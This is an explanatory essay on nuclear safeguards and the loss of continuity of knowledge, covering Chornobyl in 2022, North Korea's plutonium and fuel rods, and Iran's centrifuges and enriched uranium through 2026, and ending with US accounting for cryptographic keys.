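When data stop reaching the IAEA in Vienna, either the link or the instruments may have failed. If only the link has failed, the cameras and detectors keep storing data on site, and an inspector can collect the data later. If the instruments have stopped, the record will have a permanent gap. The IAEA cannot easily tell which has happened, because the instruments' health reports normally travel over the same link. Instrument failure was a real possibility at Chornobyl because the plant lost its connection to the electricity grid the day after the announcement, according to the IAEA's *Update 16* (2022). Without mains power, instruments run only as long as their batteries or the site's generators last.

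Inspectors and technicians visited the Chornobyl plant on 26 and 27 April. The following week the IAEA reported that it had "fully recovered" the data from all the unattended monitoring systems there, which implies that the instruments had kept recording during the two months when transmission was down. The technicians set up new satellite channels, and after further work at one remaining facility, *Update 75* (2022) announced that all of Chornobyl's safeguards data were reaching Vienna again. When transmission from Zaporizhzhia stopped on 30 May, the IAEA continued to receive data from Chornobyl.

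The failure therefore delayed the inspectors' information but did not destroy it. If someone had moved a spent fuel cask on 15 March, the IAEA would not have learned of it or had the pictures until late April. That would have been too late to intervene, but still within the three months in which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel.

During those two months, the recorders at the plant held the only copy of the data, in buildings that an occupying army controlled. The IAEA signs its data and seals its cabinets for this situation. If a soldier had smashed the recorders and the seals had also failed, a new measurement would have shown how much fuel was left, but not what had happened to it during the occupation.

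### What the plutonium showed in 1992

The dispute over North Korea (officially the DPRK) was about the past from the start. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. Its safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, published by the IAEA). On 4 May, North Korea submitted its initial report, the list of nuclear material from which a State's accounts begin. Inspectors have to check that such a list is complete as well as correct.

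The list included a small reactor at Yongbyon, which had run since 1986, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a reprocessing plant. North Korean officials showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium, about an eightieth of a significant quantity. They said they had separated it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation, or campaign, in 1990.

Plutonium retains some evidence of how it was made. The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. One of these, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The waste from a reprocessing campaign contains traces of the same fuel, so it should be consistent with the plutonium extracted from that fuel. Inspectors could therefore test North Korea's account by sampling both the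 plutonium and the waste.

From July 1992, the results showed inconsistencies. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste did not match each other. Fischer writes that the analyses showed several campaigns instead of one, which implied that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The samples could not show how much more. In January 1993, the IAEA told North Korea that it could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". Several kilograms would be most of what a bomb requires.

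No balance of the declared stock would have revealed this. If the inspectors had found every declared gram in place, the MUF would have been zero, because the extra plutonium was in neither the records nor the store.

More waste would have helped to narrow the range. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, and Fischer writes that the authorities had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. IAEA officials had briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992, but saw only the visible part of a building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, which goes beyond routine ones, to gain access to both sites and take samples.

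North Korea refused the inspection, saying that the sites were military installations with no connection to nuclear activities and that the IAEA was relying on intelligence fabricated by the United States, a hostile power. It argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage, and that the demand to open one base would lead to demands to open others. It also objected to Team Spirit, a joint US and South Korean exercise that it regarded as a rehearsal for nuclear war.

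The IAEA replied that a site's military character did not exempt it from inspection and offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets. It also said that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. North Korea had never signed a peace treaty with the United States, so its fear of espionage was understandable and could explain why it closed the buildings to inspectors. The fear did not explain why its plutonium did not match its waste.

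On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted to weapons.

### The fuel rods of 1994

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. It then claimed a "unique status", under which it would accept inspections only for what it called the continuity of safeguards. In a memorandum circulated to the UN Security Council (1994), it defined these as inspections to verify no diversion since February 1993. This excluded the earlier years, which were the ones in dispute.

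North Korea told the UN Security Council (1994) that inspectors had serviced six cameras and a spent fuel counter and replaced several dozen seals during a March inspection. But according to the IAEA, it had also kept them from doing some of the agreed work at the Radiochemical Laboratory. Blix had already told the Board in December 1993 that such limited safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

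The IAEA could also have tested North Korea's account by analysing certain rods still in the reactor to establish their age. North Korea said that this was the reactor's first core and that the crew had removed only a few rods in 1989. Some US officials suspected that it had changed far more of the fuel that year and extracted enough plutonium for one or two bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors, Citing Evasion, Leave N. Korea*.

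The IAEA needed to know where in the core each rod had been. A used rod's radioactivity depends largely on its total exposure to neutrons, which is roughly their intensity at its position multiplied by the time it spent there. Neutrons are most plentiful near the middle of a core. In a simplified example, a rod in the middle receives 1 unit of exposure a year and a rod near the edge receives 0.625 units. By 1994, an original rod that had been near the edge since 1986 would have 8 × 0.625 = 5 units, and a replacement that had been in the middle since 1989 would also have 5 × 1 = 5 units. The two rods would look the same on this measure to anyone who didn't know their positions. Someone who did could identify the replacement, because an original rod from the middle should have 8 units.

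The IAEA therefore asked to select certain rods as they came out, separate them and secure them for later measurement. North Korea called this an ad hoc inspection, the kind inspectors use to check an initial report, and said its unique status did not allow one. It repeated this refusal in a telex of 2 June, included in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994).

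It did propose an alternative, which it set out in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994):

1. The crew would unload the reactor one group of channels after another and put the 40 rods from every four channels into one basket.
2. The operators would record each basket's number, the channels its rods came from and its place in the storage pond, and inspectors would check these details.
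3. Once the unique status had ended, gamma measurements at the top and bottom of each rod would show how its exposure varied along its length.
4. Experts would compare the readings with the calculated neutron intensity along each channel and so work out the original position of every rod.

Neutron intensity varies regularly along a channel, so the readings should give some information about the order of the rods. North Korea said that experiments had confirmed the method and that the IAEA's delegation had recognised it as possible in theory. But Blix reported that any later measurement would have "no practical value", because it would depend on operators' records that nobody could verify, and because the arrangement of the core would be impossible to reconstruct. A British minister told Parliament that under the North Korean plan inspectors could not independently verify where the different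 rods had been.

The method was also circular. It inferred a rod's position from its radiation, using a calculation of how the reactor had run, but the inspectors wanted the positions in order to find out how the reactor had run. If the crew had replaced a rod in 1989, the calculation might assign it to the wrong place.

In *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, Pak (1994), the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, replied that IAEA inspectors had confirmed the records every day and had seen no diversion during the discharge. But if the crew had begun before the inspectors arrived, as The Independent reported, the inspectors could not have confirmed the records daily for the first rods removed. Pak accused the IAEA of deliberately keeping its team away at the beginning. He also complained that when North Korea offered in February 1993 to let inspectors check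 the core during refuelling, the IAEA said this would not resolve the inconsistencies. The IAEA had good reason to want to check both the waste and the core, though, since the waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had separated, and the core how much fuel it had removed from the reactor.

In a letter of 27 May quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), Blix warned the United Nations that almost half of the fuel was already out and that, at the current rate, the IAEA would lose its chance to select and secure rods "within days". It would then be unable to verify "with any degree of confidence" that all the nuclear material subject to safeguards in North Korea was in fact under safeguards. The UN Security Council said it was "gravely concerned" and urged North Korea to discharge the fuel in a way that preserved the measurements. North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the Council's statement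 "groundless", according to the IAEA's *Statement by a Spokesman for the Foreign Ministry* (1994), and the crew finished removing the fuel by mid-June.

At 40 rods to a basket, the 8,000 rods would have filled about 200 baskets. They were in the pond, where inspectors could still have counted them and estimated how much plutonium they contained. Pak may have been right that nobody diverted any rods in May 1994. But neither that nor the inspectors' measurements would show whether somebody had removed a large part of the core in 1989, because the evidence was in how the rods had been arranged there. Archaeologists face a similar problem when someone has emptied a site into buckets, because the layers that would have dated the objects are gone.

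Some of the evidence survived elsewhere. In 1998, the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the IAEA thought certain rods discharged before 1994 might be critical to establishing the reactor's history. The IAEA also still hoped to examine the waste. North Korea rejected some of the measures the IAEA proposed for preserving this evidence, calling them excessive and premature. In 2000, the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the initial report, so it still considered the task possible. Verification required North Korea's full cooperation, which the IAEA never obtained.

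### The seals of December 2002

The crisis of 1994 ended in October with the Agreed Framework, a deal between the United States and North Korea. North Korea froze its reactors and its reprocessing plant in exchange for two modern power reactors and supplies of heavy fuel oil. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously to monitor the freeze. However, North Korea did not have to settle the questions about its initial report until construction of the new reactors was well advanced. Fischer interprets the deal to mean that the United States could live with uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not with the separation of more. For the next eight years, the seals and cameras protected the frozen stock while the questions about the 1980s and early 1990s remained open.

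The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes how the freeze ended. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The consortium that supplied the fuel oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December, North Korea told the IAEA that it would lift the freeze the next day, citing the loss of the oil. The Director General replied the same day, urging North Korea not to take unilateral steps with the seals or cameras and to agree to a meeting of experts. North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave the country. It then announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective 11 January 2003.

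The IAEA knew who had broken the seals and when, so it did not need to examine any wire for tampering. But neither the seals nor the inspectors could stop North Korea from using the fuel. Inspectors returned to monitor the site in July 2007, four and a half years later. By then, North Korea had reportedly tested a nuclear weapon. The inspectors put on new seals and confirmed that five facilities had shut down.

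A gap of this length makes the stock uncertain too. Inspectors can measure whatever a State shows them, but to know whether that is everything, they need to know how much it could have produced during the gap. In Libya, inspectors could compare the drums with an earlier, verified figure. In North Korea, a reprocessing plant could have added to the stock unobserved, so any figure from 2002 was out of date. Iran's centrifuges have posed the same problem since 2021. A chip missing from a data centre is more like one of the Libyan drums, while the copying of a weight file is a past event that inspectors can detect only from its traces.

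In September 2008, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant and told inspectors they would have no further access to it. The inspectors took down the rest of their equipment at Yongbyon and left the country on 16 April 2009.

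## Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium since 2021

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in Iran twice. From February 2021, inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was building. Since June 2025, they have been unable to check a stock of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of which they had previously verified. If Iran showed them all of that uranium, they could account for most of it by measuring it. They could also count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they still wouldn't know how many it had built.

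### Recordings that stayed in Iran

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) so fast that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall and the gas closer to the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The spinning part is a thin tube called the rotor. In some designs, a long rotor is made of shorter tubes joined by bellows, flexible rings that let it bend a little as it speeds up. Rotors and bellows are difficult to make, and every centrifuge needs a rotor, so anyone who can count the rotors has a good idea of how many centrifuges a country could assemble.

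Centrifuge rotors and bellows contain no uranium, so they fall outside ordinary nuclear material accountancy. The IAEA monitored their production under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the additional protocol.

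The cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept running. Under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA, Iran stored the recordings and was to hand them over if the parties revived the deal. The IAEA's access therefore depended on negotiations about sanctions, and those negotiations failed. Inspectors at Chornobyl also had to wait for data stored on site, but they collected it after two months.

The stored record was incomplete in any case. In June 2021, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the cameras. On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the monitoring equipment, but it kept them out of Karaj, saying the agreement did not cover it. In November, Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, complained that the lack of access to Karaj was delaying the restoration of surveillance elsewhere in Iran, according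 to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022, after the agency's Board criticised Iran's cooperation. Those cameras stopped making recordings that Iran could hand over later. Around 40 other cameras, which the IAEA used under the ordinary safeguards agreement, stayed in place. Inspectors could therefore keep track of the uranium in declared plants for three more years, but they knew less and less about the centrifuges Iran was making.

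### Why counting rotors is not enough

The IAEA told its Board that it would need a new baseline, a fresh count from which to start again. It warned that this would take considerable time and would leave some uncertainty, which would grow the longer the gap lasted. The reason lies in a simple balance:

rotors ever made = installed + in store + broken + elsewhere

Inspectors can count the rotors in the first three places on the right if Iran grants access. But they have no independent figure for how many rotors Iran made during the gap, so they cannot calculate how many are elsewhere.

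Suppose, with invented figures, that Iran had made 18,000 rotors by February 2021. Inspectors return years later and count 20,000 installed, 1,500 in storage and 2,500 broken, or 24,000 in all. The workshops must have made at least 6,000 during the gap, and Iran's records may also show 6,000. But the records and the count would still agree if the workshops had made 6,400, someone had taken 400 to an undeclared building, and Iran had left those 400 out of its records.

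Uranium is easier to account for than centrifuge rotors. Enrichment doesn't create uranium, so no more can leave a plant than went in, and an earlier measurement limits what a later one should find. Rotors are more like weight files, because a workshop with enough carbon fibre or steel can always make another.

Inspectors could narrow the range by comparing the declared output with purchases of carbon fibre and special steel, the workshops' logs and the usual reject rate. If Iran had bought enough fibre for only 7,000 rotors, it could not have made 10,000. But this limit would hold only if inspectors knew about every purchase, and Iran has long bought such materials through middlemen.

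A new baseline would still be useful from the day inspectors established it. With cameras in every known workshop, the IAEA could count each new rotor and would notice if one later disappeared. It could not rule out a hidden stock made before the baseline or an undeclared workshop.

The strikes of June 2025 have made even a partial baseline harder to achieve. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, reports in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that the agency had verified 125 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) containing more than 20,000 machines in total. Many of those machines may now be wreckage in damaged halls. If Iran had removed 300 beforehand, it could list them as destroyed, and inspectors would have to look for 300 machines' worth of fragments to check the claim. This resembles diversion into MUF (material unaccounted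 for), in which a state attributes missing material to measurement error, except that Iran would attribute the missing machines to bomb damage.

The IAEA has also lost its early warning of new plants where Iran could install hidden centrifuges. Since February 2021, Iran has not applied modified Code 3.1, which requires a State to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, a State could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

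On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. The agency cancelled the inspection when the bombing began the next day, and seventeen months later inspectors had still not seen the plant. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is, whether it holds nuclear material or whether it was ever ready to run.

### The uranium of June 2025

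Inspectors were at Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day until the strikes of June 2025. Israel attacked several of the facilities between 13 and 24 June, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

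In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to the Board dated 12 November, Grossi gave an estimate of the enriched uranium that Iran had on 13 June. Most of it was in the form of UF6:

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

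Another 834.4 kg was in other forms. The 440.9 kg is the main concern, because enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% typical of weapons takes far less work than enriching it from 5%. It contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

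The IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kg was reliable for the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg, which contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. The figure applies only to that day but is easily misread as current. The Associated Press writes in WSLS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg.

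Iran may have moved the uranium before the first bombs fell. According to Rauf, Iran told the IAEA as the attacks began that it had "already adopted special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and that it would explain the measures in due time.

For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. By the end of July 2025, the agency was reminding Iran that verification was overdue. By mid-November 2026, seventeen months had passed since the last verification.

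### A year of reports

In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By 12 November, inspectors had visited seven of the thirteen facilities that the attacks had not hit and none of those they had. Grossi reported that day that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge in relation to the previously declared inventories" at the facilities that were hit. On 20 November, the Board asked him to report on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of the uranium stock before each quarterly meeting. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

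In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 27 February 2026, Grossi wrote that inspectors could say nothing about the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. He called for urgent action on the IAEA's "loss of continuity of knowledge over all previously declared nuclear material at affected facilities". By then, inspectors had visited every facility that the attacks had not affected except Karun, an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. They could also confirm that no reprocessing had taken place at two sites in Tehran as of late December.

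The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day, and inspections stopped. By the time of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. Grossi repeated the sentence on size, composition and whereabouts, but he broadened his list of what the agency could not verify. In February the list had included the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities", and in June he dropped that limit. The agency could also no longer confirm the absence of reprocessing at the two Tehran sites. Nobody had bombed those sites in June 2025, but inspectors had stopped visiting them, and their earlier findings were out of date.

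For a few weeks that summer, a diplomatic settlement seemed possible. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's condensed Persian version of Grossi's November report, describes a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. A final agreement was to decide what would happen to the enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. On 8 July, President Trump declared the memorandum over. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blames the United States for breaking it and resuming its attacks.

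Grossi told the Board on 7 September that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier. Two days later, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran, did not expect China and Russia to support new penalties in the Council (*IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

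In the latest report, dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude" that all the declared material had stayed in peaceful use, as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA had warned Iran in January that this would happen if Iran provided neither reports nor access. The agency also didn't know where the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched UF6 was.

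Bushehr, a power plant that uses Russian fuel, remained the exception. Ordinary safeguards continued there while the IAEA knew almost nothing about the material that worried it most. Inspectors checked the plant's stock in the autumn and prepared to verify spent fuel before it goes into a new dry store, which Iran expects to happen in 2027.

### What the IAEA concludes and what it does not

The IAEA described the situation in increasingly strong terms over the year. In November 2025, Grossi called the unverified highly enriched uranium "a matter of serious concern" and of compliance with the safeguards agreement. In February and June 2026, he called the lack of access a matter of "proliferation concern" and of compliance. By September, the IAEA was calling it a "serious proliferation concern".

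The IAEA says that it cannot verify the uranium and that Iran has a duty to let it do so. It has not found a diversion, and it has no measurement that shows a shortage because it has not had the opportunity to measure the uranium. Tabnak's introduction to the November report also points out that the report does not prove that nuclear material has gone to weapons.

Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the Board had no basis for a finding of non-compliance, because the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" in Iran. He is right that the IAEA has reported no diversion, but the Board did not need proof of diversion to act. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, it may act if it finds that the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion to weapons.

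The Board had already found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes and before the uranium went missing. It did so because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. According to Rauf, inspectors believed that Iran had moved material and contaminated equipment from such locations in 2003 and 2004, and found its explanations technically not credible. In June 2026, the Board also expressed deep regret that Iran had not provided the information and access needed to verify its declared material.

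Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a Reuters story from February 2026, reports that the IAEA and Western powers think most of the 60% uranium is still intact. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Grossi spoke in June 2026 of a "widespread impression" that it remained near Isfahan, where it had been before the war. These beliefs may well be correct, but they rest on earlier inspections, satellite images and whatever intelligence governments have. They do not count as verification, and Grossi does not treat them as such in his reports.

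Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) argues that without inspections, governments negotiating with Iran must rely on their own intelligence estimates, so the two sides no longer start from a shared set of facts. For example, an agreement to dilute 440.9 kg of uranium would be hard to write if one side suspected that there were only 380 kg in the tunnels.

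### The special report

Iran has to declare what uranium it has before anyone can verify it. Its safeguards agreement requires a "special report" without delay if an unusual incident may have led to a loss of nuclear material. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press article in Castanet, gives attacks and earthquakes as examples. Iran's report would have to state where the uranium is and describe the condition of both the uranium and the damaged facilities. The IAEA has also asked for updated design information, since the old plans may no longer match the buildings.

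The special report would be only a claim, but the rest of the method depends on having a claim to check. If Iran declared, for example, fourteen intact cylinders and two crushed ones, inspectors would know which sites to visit, what instruments to bring and which numbers to test. A false report would also be risky for Iran because a later inspection could contradict it, whereas without a report Iran could adapt its explanation to whatever inspectors found.

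In the Cairo agreement, Iran promised to provide the report "at the earliest possible time" but set no date. Iran ended the agreement without providing it, and a year later the IAEA still did not have the information. In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that returning to the Cairo agreement could help solve the practical problems at the bombed sites.

### Satellite images

Without access, the IAEA has relied on commercial satellite images and any intelligence governments give it. The images are useful for tracking damage on the surface. In March 2026, analysts saw damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. In some cases, they could compare what they saw with Iran's reports of the attacks.

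In a letter of 6 February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored UF6 enriched up to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels and verify the material in them as soon as possible. Iran replied that the complex had been illegally attacked and that normal safeguards were untenable. Analysts also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not confirm its nature or purpose without going there.

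Satellite images cannot show how much uranium is under a mountain or how enriched it is. Rauf describes containers about a metre long and 12 centimetres across, and estimates that the whole 60% stock would fit in 16 or more of them. Sixteen such cylinders take up about a fifth of a cubic metre, so a van would have room for them all. An image of a van at a tunnel entrance would not show whether it was carrying uranium or tools.

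A satellite that passes once a day could also easily miss a removal that takes an hour, and clouds and darkness lengthen the gaps between ordinary optical images. A tunnel entrance buried under earth in every image would be better evidence, because clearing and refilling it would take time and leave marks. Inspectors would still need to know that there was no other way in.

Satellite images are therefore most useful for deciding where to request access and for challenging declarations that don't match what analysts have seen. Inspectors cannot use them to maintain continuity of knowledge over a cylinder that is hidden from view.

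### Iran's case for refusing

In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that such inspections would be inconsistent with its essential security, and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation.

Grossi answered the next day that the cooperation required by the agreement could not depend on the elimination of perceived threats. He offered immediate talks on reporting and access at the bombed sites. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and says it is willing to take Iran's security concerns into account, but it has maintained since July 2025 that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

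In September, Najafi made the legal argument in more detail, citing two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a State to suspend a treaty obligation if unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also pointed out that the IAEA had itself stopped its work and withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. Yet he insisted that Iran had neither stopped nor suspended its obligations, but was unable to perform them.

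His argument is strongest for the bombed sites while attacks continue, because no inspectorate would send people into a damaged tunnel then, and the IAEA did withdraw. The argument is weaker for the quieter months between the two wars, when Iran let inspectors into other facilities and the IAEA was ready to discuss how to enter the damaged ones. It is weaker still for the special report, which Iranian officials could write without letting any inspectors into the country.

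Iran has a security reason to withhold that as well, since a document giving the uranium's location could help an attacker. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. In November 2026, it also objected to an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, which it said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information. Iranian officials who had seen two bombing campaigns follow critical IAEA findings would probably not find this very reassuring, even though the findings did not cause the attacks.

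Najafi also called the loss of continuity of knowledge a direct consequence of the war, for which Iran was not responsible. This fairly describes how the gap in the uranium record began, though Iran's later refusals have prolonged it. It does not apply to the centrifuges, because Iran withheld the recordings and removed the cameras years before the first strike. Chatham House notes that the IAEA had already reported in May 2025 that it no longer had continuity of knowledge of the state of Iran's programme.

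### If inspectors return

The first task would be to make the sites safe to enter. Rauf lists unexploded bombs among the hazards, along with UF6 and other uranium compounds that the strikes may have scattered. UF6 reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, so inspectors would need protective equipment even where radiation was low.

Inspectors would have a good starting point in the IAEA's records from late May and early June 2025, which give the quantity and composition of Iran's declared material and include a count of tagged cylinders. For each intact cylinder, they could read the tag, weigh the contents, measure the enrichment and take samples for laboratory analysis. Weighing alone wouldn't be enough, because UF6 enriched to 5% weighs practically the same as UF6 enriched to 60%.

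Inspectors would probably measure every container because there are so few. If the uranium were in 16 equal cylinders, each would hold about 27.6 kg, including up to 16.5 kg of uranium-235, and two together would contain more than a significant quantity. Inspectors would have to choose 11 of the 16 at random to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of two emptied cylinders. Measuring the other five would take little extra work and give a much firmer result.

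If every cylinder was present and its contents matched the IAEA's records, the agency could again account for the uranium enriched to 60% it had verified before the war. If Iran had enriched some of that uranium further, the cylinders would no longer match. The product and the leftover material should together contain all the uranium that went in, so inspectors would need to measure both.

Burst cylinders would be much harder to deal with. Suppose 100 kg of the 60% uranium had escaped into the rubble, and inspectors could estimate the amount there with a standard deviation of 20 kg. Two standard deviations would be 40 kg, containing 24 kg of uranium-235, which is almost a significant quantity. Inspectors relying on measurements alone could therefore miss the theft of nearly enough material for a bomb. They would have to look for other evidence, such as pieces of the cylinders and the pattern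 of contamination around them.

Rauf recommends that IAEA teams help Iran's atomic energy organisation recover and catalogue the material, sort it by composition and enrichment, and rebuild the material balance areas one at a time. He expects this to need careful phasing and thinks doubts about whether Iran's declarations are correct and complete might persist even then. Grossi also proposes a gradual approach in his November 2026 report, asking Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return and help build confidence for a wider agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

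## Cryptographic keys as accountable information

Governments already keep strict accounts of information that people can copy. A cryptographic key is secret information, such as a table of dial settings or a string of digits, that a cipher machine needs to scramble and unscramble messages. The United States numbers its keys, signs for them and certifies their destruction under its system for communications security (COMSEC) material, which also covers the machines and their manuals. Much of this resembles nuclear safeguards. But a spy can copy a key and leave the original in the safe. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key material to the Soviet Union for more than seventeen years before the FBI arrested him in 1985.

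### The life of a key

The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) describes a system in which individual commands store the keys but some of the accounting is centralized. Each command that holds keys has a numbered account or uses another command's, and a manager is responsible for the account's contents. A central office of record tracks material between accounts, and a controlling authority decides when a key comes into use and when users must stop using it. The central office sends teams to audit the accounts, but these teams belong to the same navy, so the system has no outside inspector equivalent to the IAEA.

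The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for US communications security, produces keys and sends them to the accounts. Most items have a short title, an edition and a serial number. For example, "USKAT D 2333 BC 18" is item 18 in edition BC of the key USKAT D 2333. Two letters on a canister of key tape give the number of authorised copies inside. AA stands for one copy each of 31 daily keys, and BB stands for three copies each of five weekly keys.

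An accounting code determines how closely the system tracks an item:

| Code | Form | Who keeps the account | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Central office | By serial number, from production to destruction |
| 2 | Physical | Central office | By quantity, from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical | Local account, after reporting receipt | By quantity |
| 6 | Electronic | Central office | From production to destruction |
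| 7 | Electronic | Facility that generated the key | Locally |

The code governs how an item is accounted for and is independent of the item's classification, which governs storage and access. Even an unclassified item can therefore have code 1.

The recipient signs for every item that changes hands, so the receipts form a chain from the producer to the user. Managers take inventories periodically, and some units also count their material at every shift change. Managers must also report any item they find that is not in their records.

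Under a rule called two-person integrity, nobody may be alone with the most sensitive keys. The keys' safe has two locks, and no one person can open both. The U.S. Air Force applies this rule to all Top Secret keys and to the Top Secret equipment that generates keys. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2025), a checklist for security reviewers, requires users to keep a cipher machine that contains a key in an approved safe, vault or secure room. Otherwise, they must remove the key and store it separately whenever no cleared person is watching the machine.

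A key is held in reserve until its start date and superseded when its period of use ends, which can last a day or several months. Users then have to destroy it within a set time. For Top Secret material, two people destroy the key together and sign a certificate. This removes that copy from the accounting records, much as a shipping document removes a drum of uranium from a plant's inventory.

### Keys without paper

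Electronic keys fit this scheme less well. The Navy's software can give them the accounting number 0, and only keys designated "copy none, move once" get their own number. This is presumably because a serial number identifies a single copy, so it would mean little for a file that users are allowed to copy.

The rules do cover copying when a key changes form. If a manager loads a physical key into the electronic system to send it to another command, the U.S. Navy treats this as reproduction, and the controlling authority has to approve it. A key with accounting code 1 becomes code 6, and one with code 4 becomes code 7. The physical and electronic versions expire on the same date and belong in the same month's destruction report. Keys from certain other generating devices have no accounting code.

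In one case, the accounting records list a key as destroyed while it is still in use. After loading certain keys into the device that generates and protects keys for the account, the manager must record them as destroyed, under the heading "filled in end equipment". The manager can then wipe the token that carried the key, but the key remains in the device, and its safety then depends on whoever guards that device.

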